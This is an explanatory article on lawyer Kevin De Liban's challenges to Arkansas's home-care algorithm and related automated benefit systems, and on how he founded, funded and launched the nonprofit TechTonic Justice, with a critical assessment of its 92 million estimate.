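# Kevin De Liban and the founding of TechTonic Justice

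## Why did Kevin De Liban leave legal aid to start TechTonic Justice?

Kevin De Liban is an American lawyer and the founder and president of TechTonic Justice, a US nonprofit he launched in November 2024 to help low-income people and their advocates resist harmful uses of artificial intelligence (AI). Before that, he spent more than twelve years at Legal Aid of Arkansas, most recently as its director of advocacy. According to his TechTonic Justice biography, *Kevin De Liban*, he represented over 1,800 people there in matters ranging from health care and workers' rights to special education and domestic violence.

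Legal aid lawyers give free help in civil matters, such as benefits and housing, to people who cannot afford a lawyer. Many of De Liban's clients depended on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, which the states run under federal rules. Every state uses some of its Medicaid money for home care, paying caregivers to help elderly or disabled people get out of bed, bathe, cook and clean so that they can live at home instead of in a nursing facility. Home care also costs less. *ARChoices*, Legal Aid of Arkansas' 2017 guide for people on the state's home care programme, cites state estimates that put the average total cost at about $18,170 for a person on the programme and $50,100 for a person in an institution.

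### How answers became hours

Until 2013 a nurse in Arkansas visited each applicant, asked about 30 questions and decided how many hours of care the person should get each week. That year the state introduced ArPath, a questionnaire of more than 280 questions, though according to Legal Aid of Arkansas the nurse still chose the hours. In January 2016 the state merged two older programmes into one, ARChoices, and took that choice away from the nurses. They still asked the questions and generally scored the answers from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent). Software then used rules called Resource Utilization Groups to place each person in one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of weekly hours chosen by the state. Legal Aid wrote that officials had admitted in court documents to losing the data behind those numbers.

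The rules were a 16-page scoring formula that did not learn from data, but De Liban counts such formulas as AI. In the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Another AI Conversation*, a podcast recorded in April 2026, he described the Arkansas system as "something we would now definitely call AI".

A person's group could depend on ventilator use, pressure sores, certain diagnoses, and how much help the person needed to move in bed, use the toilet or eat. Eating meant only getting food into the mouth. De Liban said in CXOTalk's *AI Failure*, a 2025 interview, that the ability to prepare food or bathe did not count. Legal Aid's guide confirms this for meals, and its incomplete list of factors does not mention bathing. De Liban also recorded what he called "algorithmic absurdities". In one case, an assessor had noted that a client had no foot problems because the client was an amputee.

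De Liban first heard of the change from Bradley Ledgerwood, a man with cerebral palsy whose parents cared for him at home. The state had paid for 56 hours of their care a week, based on a nurse's assessment. According to *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020), the algorithm cut this to 32 hours, though his condition had not changed, and the family began to consider a nursing facility. In TechTonic Justice's *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, De Liban describes other clients who fared worse between 2016 and 2018. They lay in their own waste, got bedsores because nobody turned them, and missed medical appointments.

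It is fairly clear how many people lost care, but not how much they lost. A state review in May 2016 found that 47 percent of those on the programme had received cuts, which Legal Aid put at about 4,000 people. The state published nothing on the average size of the cuts, or of the increases that others received. Around 100 people had come to Legal Aid by the time it wrote its guide. Most of them had been getting 40 hours or more and had lost between 20 and 60 percent. Legal Aid inferred that the most severely disabled people had suffered most. That may be right, but the inference was based on people who sought legal help, which those whose hours increased had no reason to do.

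Arkansas gave two reasons for the switch. The federal agency that oversees Medicaid had approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would adopt "an objective tool" for allocating hours, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. State officials also argued that the old method, which relied on each nurse's judgment, was open to favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

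### What the courts decided

Legal Aid sued in federal court in May 2016 on behalf of Ledgerwood and an elderly woman, Ethel Jacobs. The judge, D. P. Marshall Jr., dismissed Ledgerwood from the case in July for lack of standing, according to the docket in Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016). He ordered the state not to reduce Jacobs's care until he had ruled, but declined to interfere with the programme as a whole.

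The judge ruled on 1 November 2016, after a three-day trial. Jacobs won on notice, the duty to tell people about a cut in terms that let them contest it. She lost on "ascertainable standards", the claim that the state must decide such cases by standards people can discover and check. The state therefore had to write better letters but could keep using its algorithm. The judge also dismissed her claims about hearings but left her free to bring them again, according to the judgment in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas' *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016).

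The litigation did uncover facts that nobody outside the state government could have found. The head of the responsible division and his senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of no one in the department who could explain it. At the trial, the department's software and the founder of the Resource Utilization Groups system reached different results for the same client. Legal Aid's lawyers also learned that the company implementing the tool had not properly accounted for diabetes and cerebral palsy, a mistake that reduced hundreds of people's hours (The Markup, *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?*, 2020).

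In January 2017, seven beneficiaries filed a second lawsuit, in state court, challenging how Arkansas had adopted the algorithm. State law requires agencies to give public notice of new rules, and the plaintiffs argued that the notice for ARChoices had not mentioned the new method of setting hours. They alleged that their hours had been cut by an average of 43 percent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. In February, Circuit Judge Wendell Griffen issued a temporary order protecting the seven. The department argued on appeal that it had substantially complied with the notice law, that beneficiaries knew of the change anyway, and that money could compensate for any harm. The Arkansas Supreme Court rejected these arguments on 9 November 2017, according to a summary of the opinion by the legal research site Midpage. The justices held that going without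 food or lying in soiled clothing was irreparable harm.

On 14 May 2018 Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm for anyone in the state until it had adopted the rule properly. The department responded with an emergency rule, which a legislative committee approved the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The emergency rule led to a contempt order against the department, but the state Supreme Court overturned it. De Liban said he respected the opinion but agreed with the dissent that the department had tried to "run around a lawful court order", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court order*. A permanent version of the rule took effect on 1 October 2018. Griffen found that the department had followed the procedure this time and dissolved his injunction.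 In April 2019 the state Supreme Court dismissed the rest of the case as moot in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

In TechTonic Justice's simpler account, a court threw out the algorithm and the legislature told the state to get rid of it. Both happened, but the court opinions suggest that the legislature's action mattered more in the long run, because the court order lasted only until the state had completed the required paperwork. Legal Aid also ran a public campaign. It held workshops around Arkansas and broadcast them on Facebook for people who could not travel. It made videos of clients' lives that at least 30,000 people saw, and gave journalists material, including for a three-part series on Arkansas television. TechTonic Justice credits the coverage with forcing the state to fix errors and turning legislators against the system. De Liban calls this mix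 of lawsuits, organising, public education and media work "multidimensional advocacy".

### The second algorithm

On 1 January 2019 Arkansas replaced the algorithm with a new one. Nurses employed by the company Optum now asked the questions, and software sorted the answers into tiers that determined whether a person qualified for home care at all. By De Liban's count, the new system found about 30 percent of the people on the programme ineligible.

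One of them was Ginger Elder. Under the old algorithm, the state had raised her hours in each of three years, to about 30 a week. After an assessment in January 2019, it decided to end her care. She appealed, which under Medicaid rules should have kept her care in place until a hearing. The state had received her appeal by 25 March but stopped her care that day, and she went without it for two months. *Elder v. Putnam* (2021), a court order from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, sets out these allegations and those of two other plaintiffs. The three plaintiffs claimed that the same thing had happened to about 30 people.

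This lawsuit targeted officials personally. People who sue a state over Medicaid can usually win a change in practice but no money, because states have sovereign immunity, and qualified immunity generally protects individual officials too. The district court refused to dismiss the case in March 2021, and a federal appeals court agreed on 9 December 2022. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Huge win for Medicaid recipients in the federal 8th Circuit Court* (2022) described the second ruling as a victory that held officials responsible, though the ruling only allowed the claims to go forward. The state then settled for almost $500,000 and promised to fix its appeals process and explain cuts better, according to the 2019–2023 section of TechTonic Justice's *Medicaid Home-Based Care*. De Liban says there that Legal Aid had warned the state more than 20 times that it was breaking the law.

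### Other fights, and a first attempt at something national

De Liban's other large case at Legal Aid concerned Medicaid work requirements, which end people's coverage unless they document work or other approved activity, or prove an exemption. Arkansas introduced them in 2018, and about 18,000 people lost their insurance in five months. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Kevin De Liban, Director of Advocacy*, Legal Aid challenged the rules in federal court with the National Health Law Program and the Southern Poverty Law Center, two national organisations, and stopped them. This win ended the policy itself, which the home care judgments never quite did.

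The office kept encountering algorithms in its work. During the pandemic, many people called about unemployment benefits that had not arrived, and the state had told a reporter that it was using an algorithm to process claims. De Liban's colleague Trevor Hawkins told EPIC, a privacy research group, that Legal Aid took this as "a red flag". That dispute also went to court. In 2022 De Liban founded the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub with colleagues from the National Health Law Program and from Upturn, a group that studies technology and inequality. The hub brought together public interest lawyers and technologists to contest harmful technology in public benefits across the country.

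### His reasons for leaving

When the broadcaster Sonali Kolhatkar asked De Liban in 2026 why he had set up TechTonic Justice, he began with Arkansas. He had encountered these systems in home care, then in other benefits, then in housing, employment and schooling. He had concluded that everyone was "woefully underprepared" and that nobody was putting resources into fighting the systems "from the ground level up". In his view, the organisations already working on AI were not set up to both fight the immediate harms and build enough long-term power to win changes that would prevent them.

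Scale was another reason. De Liban told The Lever, a news outlet, in February 2025 that existing legal mechanisms were "totally insufficient to deal with the scale and scope of harms". According to the outlet's reporter, he won case after case in Arkansas, and each win made it clearer that individual victories could not keep up with the number of decisions governments were handing to machines.

The federal case illustrates what he meant. Judge Marshall awarded Legal Aid a fee for 378.9 hours of work, half of what it had asked for, in a case that by then had one plaintiff. Legal Aid's other clients, and the thousands of people who never called, had to fight for their own hours of care. A win in Arkansas also didn't help anyone in other states. Idaho had adopted a similar tool around 2011, and funds for some people there dropped by as much as 42 percent. The state called the formula a trade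 secret, and it took a lawsuit by the local branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) to establish that the underlying data were so poor that officials had thrown most of them away.

That history also counts against the bleakest of his statements. The ACLU of Idaho was fighting from the ground up before he was, the National Health Law Program had worked beside him, and he had helped to found the Hub two years before he left. More accurately, the resources were small and scattered. He also gave these explanations after the launch, when he had a new organisation to justify. He does not complain in them about legal aid itself, and TechTonic Justice says that part of its purpose is to support legal aid programmes.

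### The argument underneath

De Liban explained the move most fully in *AI Means ‘Oh No’ for Low-Income Americans*, an article for the website Inequality.org. He first argues that a biased or careless caseworker can harm the few hundred people whose cases they handle, while a coding error or cruel policy in an automated system affects thousands or millions at once. The cerebral palsy error in Arkansas is a good example of such an automated failure.

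AI is also opaque. Agencies and companies often have no duty to disclose that they use it, and those that do disclose it may not explain how it works. De Liban adds that the technology's apparent sophistication lends "a cloak of rationality" to decisions that hurt poor people, so a cut in benefits looks like a measurement of need. He infers from these three features that a person can rarely fight such a decision alone. It is hard to prove a system wrong without knowing how it works or even that it exists, and an official may trust the system over the evidence anyway.

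Elected officials face no consequences when benefit systems fail, De Liban writes, pointing to the governors of Texas and Florida, who survived such failures. In the CXOTalk interview, he explained that poor people are seldom a powerful political bloc, so those who hurt them rarely lose a job or an election. Vendors avoid consequences too. One developer of Medicaid eligibility systems has won $6 billion in contracts although its systems have failed in similar ways in several states. People who are harmed have to rely on legal claims designed for other purposes, usually about discrimination or procedure, which tend to become available only after the harm and bring limited relief. Lawsuits are also expensive, and legal aid offices may not be able to meet the demand. In *Preventing Harm Amidst the AI Hype* (2025), an episode of the legal aid podcast Talk Justice, he concluded that people who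 ask the public to trust AI are really asking it to accept more risk, which falls on those least able to bear it.

De Liban's own record is the obvious objection to the article's claim that AI decision-making defies "all existing accountability mechanisms". In Arkansas, judges halted one algorithm and let a lawsuit over the next one proceed until the state paid. Legislators and journalists also helped. Scale even helped the plaintiffs, because a single order in May 2018 covered everyone on the programme, which no order against an individual nurse could have done.

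The same article also makes a weaker claim, that lawsuits have had "some success" but are not enough, and the evidence supports this much better. More than two years passed between the first cuts and the statewide order, and in the meantime the state court's protection covered seven people. Legal Aid won its challenge to how the state had announced and explained the algorithm. It did not get a ruling that the algorithm allotted too little care or measured the wrong things, and the state was free to replace the algorithm, which it did.

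Another objection is that a standard formula may treat people more evenly than individual discretion, because two people with the same answers get the same hours whichever nurse assesses them. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who developed the Arkansas algorithm, has defended it as a research-based way for officials to distribute limited care sensibly, though he thought Arkansas had introduced it badly and says he had advised a gradual change. De Liban does not really have an answer to the general point. He prefers nurses partly because he trusts their judgment, and he told CXOTalk that people know "instinctively or through medical discretion" what to look at when they judge how much care someone needs. Neither side has produced figures on how much the nurses' decisions used to vary.

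Arkansas does show how much has to go right before a formula delivers that evenness. A nurse still scored the assessment, and De Liban reported that people whose condition hadn't changed received very different scores from one assessment to the next (Fries says studies suggest this is rare). The software also has to match the design, and for people with diabetes or cerebral palsy it did not. Finally, the formula has to measure the right thing. The Markup describes a widely used health care algorithm that left out race and ranked patients by what their care had cost. Because less is spent on Black patients than on others who are equally sick, the algorithm consistently passed them over. Researchers calculated that removing the bias would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra care from 17.7 to 46.5.

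Mila Gascó-Hernandez, who directs research at the Center for Technology in Government at the University at Albany, raised a broader version of the objection with De Liban on the Rockefeller Institute of Government podcast. She said the harms he described are older than AI and depend on a country's institutions, so one cannot conclude that using AI in government is always bad. De Liban replied that AI is dangerous in the United States precisely because of the history of American institutions. He wants a ban on AI that denies people health care, but he finds its use "more defensible" when it approves care, since people who get the care have no denial to fight.

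## What is TechTonic Justice for, and who paid for its launch?

According to its mission statement, TechTonic Justice exists to build "long-term power among the people and communities that AI is leaving behind". By this it means people subject to decisions involving AI, such as a patient who loses Medicaid, a tenant turned down by a landlord or a teenager whom a school labels a likely dropout. It wants them to have a say in whether AI plays any part in such decisions and to be able to fight it when it does harm, rather than to have better access to technology.

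TechTonic Justice expects to do this through legal aid organisations, frontline service providers, grassroots organisers and the affected communities themselves. Its profile on a nonprofit jobs site, Idealist's *TechTonic Justice*, describes the method as supporting people, bringing them together and spurring them to "litigate, educate, and organize". The mission statement neither defines power nor gives a way to measure it, so it will be hard to judge whether the organisation has succeeded.

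### The four lines of work

TechTonic Justice trains lawyers at legal aid programmes to sue over harmful AI and to contest it outside court, and the lawyers then represent their own clients. De Liban and his colleagues had to work out for themselves how the Arkansas algorithm turned answers into hours of care. An office that has had the training should have less to work out on its own.

Community education is for a wider group, including advocates and service providers who may be the first to hear that someone has lost a benefit. TechTonic Justice produces the materials and runs the sessions, and local organisations use what they learn to warn and organise people. TechTonic Justice also publishes a guide for the general public on how to recognise AI in a decision.

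TechTonic Justice offers direct technical support to people who are already in a dispute. A legal aid office might want help with a lawsuit, while a community group might want a leaflet or a plan for involving its members. Despite its name, the support includes legal expertise as well as knowledge of the technology.

The remaining line of work is public policy. TechTonic Justice argues that discussions of AI accountability often leave out the people AI has hurt most and their advocates. It plans to use its contacts and experience to give them more influence over policy proposals. By February 2025, De Liban was making the case himself in the political newspaper The Hill and on the public radio network NPR, according to The Lever.

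### How a local lawyer might use the help

In a hypothetical case, a woman with multiple sclerosis in a southern state gets 40 hours of home care a week. After a routine reassessment, she learns by letter that she will now get 24, although her condition has not changed. She calls the local legal aid office.

A lawyer who had never seen such a system might assume that the nurse had misjudged her, and collect letters from her doctors for a hearing. A lawyer with the training would suspect that a formula had cut her hours, appeal quickly enough to keep the 40 hours in place until the hearing, then ask the state for the nurse's answers, the scoring rules and any contract with a software company.

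Once the documents arrived, TechTonic Justice's staff could help the lawyer read the rules and calculate the woman's score by hand. If their result differed from the software's, the state would probably have made the same mistake with other people, as happened in Arkansas to people with diabetes and cerebral palsy. If the results matched, the lawyer could still check whether the letter explained the cut properly and whether the state had given public notice of the formula. Plaintiffs in Arkansas won on both points. A local disability group could use TechTonic Justice's materials to find others who had received the same letter, and the woman could tell state legislators what she could no longer do without those 16 hours of care.

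Any of these steps could fail. The state might call its formula a trade secret, as Idaho did, and the lawyer would then have to go to court to see it. Finding the fault may not get it fixed quickly either. In late 2022 Robert Austin was living in his car in El Paso, Texas, with his young daughter. The state denied them food stamps and other aid they were eligible for, and kept asking him for the same forms. Lawyers at Texas RioGrande Legal Aid found that the state's automated verification system, built by the consulting firm Deloitte, had lost paperwork, sent incorrect notices and wrongly denied people benefits. Austin still spent the next two years reapplying, and lost the car. De Liban had no part in the case, which The Lever reported. It suggests that a capable legal aid office can uncover a faulty system without outside help. Getting the state to fix a particular family's case is harder,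 and training alone may not change that.

### Why it mainly leaves the clients to others

TechTonic Justice chose to work "mainly" through local groups rather than as a law firm with its own clients, and its job advertisements from 2025 and 2026 still use that word. It says that investing in people who already work in the affected communities lets everyone draw on their collective power.

A stronger argument is that a small team could not quickly represent everyone affected. At Legal Aid of Arkansas, De Liban represented roughly 150 people a year. At that pace, five lawyers would need more than five years to represent the about 4,000 people whose care Arkansas cut in a single programme. Legal aid offices already exist across the country, and people in trouble call them. Their lawyers know the local agencies and judges, and will still be there when the state replaces one algorithm with another.

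This argument applies to representing people one at a time, but not to a small organisation bringing a few large lawsuits. A national group could look for cases like the one that stopped the Arkansas algorithm for everyone in 2018, and litigate them itself. The word "mainly" allows TechTonic Justice to do this, and there are good reasons to keep that option.

Relying on local offices has drawbacks too. Training teaches legal aid lawyers new skills but doesn't give them more time to use them. People near a weak or overstretched office will benefit less from the model than people near a strong one, though they may need it more. TechTonic Justice also gives up control, because the local lawyer and the client decide whether to sue and when to settle. A lawyer's duty is rightly to the client, but this can conflict with the aim of changing the whole system, since a settlement that restores one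 person's care may leave the formula in place for everybody else. When a local office wins, it is also difficult to tell how much TechTonic Justice contributed.

### When it launched

TechTonic Justice says it launched on 19 November 2024, but MediaWell, a website of the Social Science Research Council, lists its launch report under an earlier date, 7 November. The report, *Inescapable AI* (2024), is about how AI affects low-income people. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a research nonprofit whose work the report mentions, lists it under its subtitle, as De Liban's *The Ways AI Decides How Low-Income People Work, Live, Learn, and Survive*, and gives only the month.

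Both dates may be right. The organisation could have put the report on its website before announcing it, and MediaWell could have taken its date from the web page, though there is no direct evidence for this. The organisation's own date is the better one for the launch, and "November 2024" is the safest date for the report. De Liban also gave November 2024 when Kolhatkar interviewed him.

### Who paid

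The Ford Foundation, one of the largest private foundations in the United States, had already approved a $300,000 grant in August 2024, covering July 2024 to June 2025. The grant was core support, which funds an organisation as a whole rather than a single project (Ford Foundation, *Core support for TechTonic Justice to address the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2024). Ford described its purpose with the same three verbs that TechTonic Justice uses, "supporting, coalescing, and catalyzing", so it was probably backing De Liban's plan much as he had written it.

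The other known funder is the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which funds projects that use AI for public benefit and groups that work on how to govern it. It gave TechTonic Justice $100,000 in 2024, according to the list of that year's grants in its *Redefining AI Innovation With Social Purpose* (2024). The foundation published the list on 17 December, about a month after the launch, but didn't say when it had made each grant. It gave another $250,000 in 2025, according to its *As the World Races to Accelerate AI*. That was about half the average for the 149 grants it announced for the year.

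These three grants total $650,000, but the 2025 grant came too late to pay for the launch. Ford's money certainly could have paid for it, and McGovern's first $100,000 may have.

The $650,000 is not the whole budget. Other donors may have made grants without publishing them, and little financial information is available. Gudsy's *Techtonic Justice Inc*, an entry in an online directory of nonprofits, lists income and assets as each between $100,000 and $500,000, but doesn't give a year. Those figures may leave out Ford's grant, because Ford did not pay TechTonic Justice directly.

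### From sponsored project to independent charity

Ford paid the $300,000 to Social Good Fund, a fiscal sponsor. Fiscal sponsors are established charities that receive and manage grants for projects without their own tax-exempt status, and Social Good Fund supports more than 500 of them. The arrangement made sense in August 2024 because TechTonic Justice did not have that status until November, the month of its launch. The US tax authorities then recognised it as a 501(c)(3) organisation, a charity whose donors can make tax-deductible gifts. Its legal name, according to Gudsy, is Techtonic Justice Inc.

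TechTonic Justice seems to have completed its move to independence by the time of McGovern's second grant. Its 2025 entry in the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's database, *Our Grants*, lists no fiscal sponsor. This is evidence of independence because the database does list sponsors for other recipients, including Social Good Fund for one of them. It is less clear how the foundation paid the 2024 grant, because its annual announcements list only the recipient, even where the database shows a sponsor.

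As an independent organisation, TechTonic Justice has to do paperwork that a sponsor would otherwise handle. Its advertisement *Operations Coordinator*, which was online in September 2026, was for someone to help part-time with accounting and compliance.

### A funder that also pays for AI

The McGovern Foundation supports some uses of AI. When it announced its 2024 grants, its president, Vilas Dhar, said that AI could "become a force for good". In 2025 it gave $400,000 to mRelief for AI tools that make it easier to get food assistance through the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), $300,000 to Upsolve for AI tools to help low-income Americans get debt relief, and $500,000 to Learning Collider for an AI assistant for low-income renters. Each of these grants was larger than the one to TechTonic Justice.

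The foundation has argued that AI should serve public purposes and that communities should help design and govern it, so it evidently does not think AI should stay out of poor people's lives. Funding both mRelief and TechTonic Justice is consistent with that position. The foundation described its TechTonic Justice grants as helping communities and advocates to "influence decisions about AI use", which is milder than the organisation's own language of resisting harm.

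This doesn't mean that TechTonic Justice endorses the tools or that the foundation controls what it does. The two kinds of work can also be reconciled, since software that helps a person apply for food assistance is quite different from software that decides whether the person gets it. There is little sign that money from an optimistic funder has made De Liban more cautious in his advocacy. After both grants, he called for a ban on AI that denies care.

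### A small, remote organisation

TechTonic Justice is based in Los Angeles, with a registered address in Reseda, a neighbourhood in the north-west of the city. It offers its services nationwide but concentrates on the South and the West Coast. Its profile gives no reason for that choice, which probably reflects De Liban's years in Arkansas and the base in California. Staff work from home, so the address matters less than it would for a legal aid office. A mid-2025 advertisement for an experienced attorney described the post as fully remote, with one or two trips a month, and by that autumn TechTonic Justice's *Technologist, Medicaid and Other Public Benefit Systems* called the whole group "a remote organization".

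TechTonic Justice had a staff of about five in autumn 2025. It had offered the attorney between $95,000 and $125,000 a year. Five full-time salaries at the bottom of that range would total $475,000, before benefits, travel and other expenses. Ford's grant period had ended in June, and McGovern's $250,000 would have covered only about half of that. Some of the five may have earned less or worked part-time, but TechTonic Justice probably had savings or other donors by then.

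## What did the launch report find, and how far does its evidence go?

De Liban's launch report, *Inescapable AI*, estimates that AI decides "some basic aspect" of life for essentially all 92 million low-income people in the United States, counting anyone whose income is below twice the federal poverty line. This is TechTonic Justice's best-known figure, and the new organisation calls the report the first known attempt to explain and quantify how far such decisions reach. De Liban also had a political purpose, which was to "take stock and correct course" before AI became an accepted way to make important decisions about poor people.

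The number depends on a broad definition of AI, which De Liban spelled out the following year in *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on human oversight of benefit systems (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025). The definition includes machine learning, the language models behind chatbots, and any technology that applies fixed rules until somebody changes them. A program that compares an applicant's details across several databases is AI under this definition, and so is a points-based assessment like the one in Arkansas.

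### The estimates

For each area of life, TechTonic Justice reports how many people AI reaches and how. In health insurance, AI usually reaches people through prior authorisation, which requires an insurer to approve a treatment before paying for it. Medicare Advantage plans are privately run plans within Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people and some disabled people.

| Area | Low-income people | How AI reaches them |
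|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | 73 million | Eligibility and enrolment, home care hours, or prior authorisation where private companies manage the programme |
| SNAP | 42 million | Eligibility and enrolment, or fraud detection |
| Housing | 39.8 million, in 16.3 million households | Landlords' background screening |
| Work | At least 32.4 million low-wage workers | Hiring, monitoring and evaluation (24.4 million), or pay-setting for full-time gig workers (8 million) |
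| Private health insurance | 30.6 million | Prior authorisation |
| Medicare Advantage | 16.5 million | Prior authorisation |
| Schools | 13.25 million children | Predictions of dropping out or committing crimes |
| Social Security disability benefits | 10.6 million | Eligibility decisions and checks on assets, including planned uses |
| Language services | 5 million | Machine translation in places such as benefit offices, hospitals and courts |
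| Domestic violence | At least 2 million | Police assessments of the risk of further violence |
| Unemployment insurance | 1.1 million | Eligibility, identity checks and fraud detection |
| Child welfare | At least 72,000 children | Predictions of neglect |

Most of these figures seem to count people in programmes or groups where such systems are used, rather than decisions traced to software. For example, everyone on Medicaid has to go through eligibility and enrolment, so using such systems at that stage is enough for the whole programme to be counted.

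The work figure counts low-wage workers, some of whom live in households above the income threshold because a partner earns more. The disability figure covers "current or planned uses" without separating the two, so some of the 10.6 million may have had no contact with AI in that programme when the report came out. The housing figure has some outside support from a survey in TechEquity's *Screened out of housing* (2024), which found that AI-enabled screening was most common among landlords who serve lower-income renters.

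### How the total reaches 92 million

The figures for Medicaid, SNAP, housing, private insurance and Medicare Advantage add up to 201.9 million, more than twice the country's 92 million low-income people. They should not be added together because the groups overlap. A woman who rents her home and gets Medicaid and SNAP may be counted in three rows of the table.

The total therefore counts anyone who belongs to at least one group. De Liban gave the same explanation on CXOTalk, saying that AI may not decide all of these matters for a given person but decides at least one. People on Medicaid make up about 79 percent of the 92 million. The remaining groups must add roughly 19 million more people, but that cannot be confirmed from the separate figures, which don't show how many of the privately insured, for example, were also on Medicaid.

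The claim is still plausible. The 30.6 million people with private insurance would more than fill the gap if most of them were not on Medicaid, and many people without insurance rent their homes or have low-wage jobs. "Essentially all" allows for a few exceptions, most likely people such as retired homeowners who have traditional Medicare and claim no other benefits.

### Exposure, decision and harm

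The estimates measure exposure, meaning that a person belongs to a group whose cases pass through an AI system. Saying that the system determines the outcome is a stronger claim, and saying that the person is worse off is stronger still. TechTonic Justice uses "exposed" in the individual estimates but "decided" in the headline. It lists harms for each area, such as lost health insurance, but does not estimate how many people suffered them.

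Suppose three people try to renew their Medicaid. Software looks up the first person's income, but a caseworker makes the decision. The software rejects the second person, who earns too much to qualify, and the third, because it lost his payslip. All three count as exposed, although the software decided only two of the cases and only one person wrongly lost his insurance.

How often exposure to software amounts to a decision by the software depends on what the people working with it do. De Liban told CXOTalk about a health insurer whose doctor supposedly reviewed the software's output but handled about 60 requests a minute. At that speed, the software is making the decision. Tenant screening can work in a similar way. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI + Tenant Screening* describes a renter, Mary Louis, who had a housing voucher, a cosigner with good credit and a recommendation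 from her landlord of 17 years. The screening company SafeRent still scored her too low, and she had to take a more expensive apartment. SafeRent later settled a lawsuit over its treatment of vouchers for $2.275 million. Neither case shows how often other doctors or landlords overrule the software.

TechTonic Justice concedes that the decisions "may not be universally negative". Its clearest figures for harm come from three states: 4,000 disabled people whose home care Arkansas cut, 40,000 people whom Michigan falsely accused of unemployment fraud, and 4 million people in Texas who were at risk of losing their health insurance. The Arkansas and Michigan cases total 44,000 people, or about one in every 2,100 of the 92 million. Because these cases are examples and not an estimate of all the harm, the small share does not show that harm is rare, but the 92 million figure is of little use for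 judging how much harm there is.

### Michigan's 40,000

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used software called MiDAS to find fraud in unemployment claims. The software was simple. It followed logic trees, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a federal appeals court ruling. Failing to return a questionnaire or choosing certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud.

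The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud penalties that people had not appealed. Reviewers reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 cases the computer had decided by itself and 44 percent of the other 22,589, which it had passed to an investigator. The figures come from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

TechTonic Justice's figure of 40,000 is therefore about the right size, though exactly what it counts is unclear. It nearly matches the number of cases that the computer decided alone, of which about 34,200 were wrong. Including the investigators' cases brings the reversals to about 44,100, but some people had more than one case, and the period's fraud cases involved 49,910 people. If the wrong findings were spread among those people in the same way as the other findings, the review cleared roughly 32,000 to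 35,000 people. Others had already won on appeal. Michigan Public (2022), a radio network, also reported that the system had wrongly accused about 40,000 people.

Most of the people the review cleared had received benefits they were not entitled to, but they had not intended to commit fraud, so the accusation was false. The review also complicates the case for human decisions, because findings that had gone to an investigator were still wrong 44 percent of the time. The computer was wrong much more often when it decided alone, although the cases it sent to investigators may have been different from the ones it decided itself.

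Michigan stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015, and after the review it began refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). In January 2024, a court approved a separate $20 million settlement to compensate people for the harm itself, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). It covered about 3,000 people, fewer than the refunds had reached, partly because a 2019 Michigan Supreme Court ruling limited the case to people from whom the state had first taken money on or after 9 March 2015, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022).

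### Texas's 4 million

The Texas figure rests on much less evidence. In January 2024 the National Health Law Program asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to investigate the eligibility system Deloitte had built for the state. It alleged that the system did not reliably renew people's coverage automatically, recognise documents they had sent or decide correctly who was eligible. Its summary, *FTC Complaint Requests Investigation into Deloitte's Texas Medicaid Eligibility System* (2024), puts the number of people harmed by losing coverage in the "hundreds of thousands". These are allegations by a group that works with De Liban, not court findings.

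The two numbers are compatible, since 4 million people could have been at risk while a few hundred thousand lost their insurance. But "potential loss" is another measure of exposure, and TechTonic Justice lists it alongside two counts of people who had actually suffered a cut or an accusation.

A ruling in Tennessee makes the allegations more believable. A federal judge there found that another Deloitte-built system had failed to determine eligibility accurately and had wrongly ended people's coverage, according to *Judge Rules Thousands Illegally Booted off Tennessee Medicaid by Deloitte System*, a report by the advocacy site TDMR. The ruling does not establish how many Texans lost coverage or how much of the loss was the software's fault. Kenneth Smith, a Deloitte executive, said that states own such systems and direct how they operate, The Texas Tribune reported. According to the Milbank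 Memorial Fund, a health policy foundation, Medicaid's rules are so sensitive to small changes in income, health or family status that people would keep losing coverage even if the software made no mistakes.

### Whether simple software should count

Many people would not call these systems AI. Aspen Digital's primer *AI 101* uses the term only for machine learning. That definition excludes the Arkansas formula and Michigan's logic trees, which are the two best-documented examples of harm.

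Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban accept that others define AI more narrowly, and that some see rule-based software as a separate problem with its own uses and risks. They reply that the two technologies fail in similar ways. Programmers can mistranslate a rule into code, the data can be wrong in ways a caseworker might have noticed, and nobody is left to use judgement when a case does not fit. De Liban's objections about scale and opacity also apply to both, and people often cannot tell which they are dealing with. AI Myths' *The term AI has a clear meaning* adds that the term's futuristic aura can distract people from the harm that ordinary technology does.

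Michigan's system treated an unreturned form as fraud, and a more advanced system could hardly have done much more harm. It makes sense for a lawyer whose client has lost her benefits to treat simple and advanced systems together.

The reply is less convincing as a defence of the 92 million figure. Agencies have used automation for decades, as TechTonic Justice points out, and a definition that includes software for applying eligibility rules covers nearly everyone on public benefits. A count made ten years earlier might have been almost as high. The figure is therefore poor evidence that AI is spreading, though readers who associate AI with chatbots are likely to take it that way.

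### The people it helps

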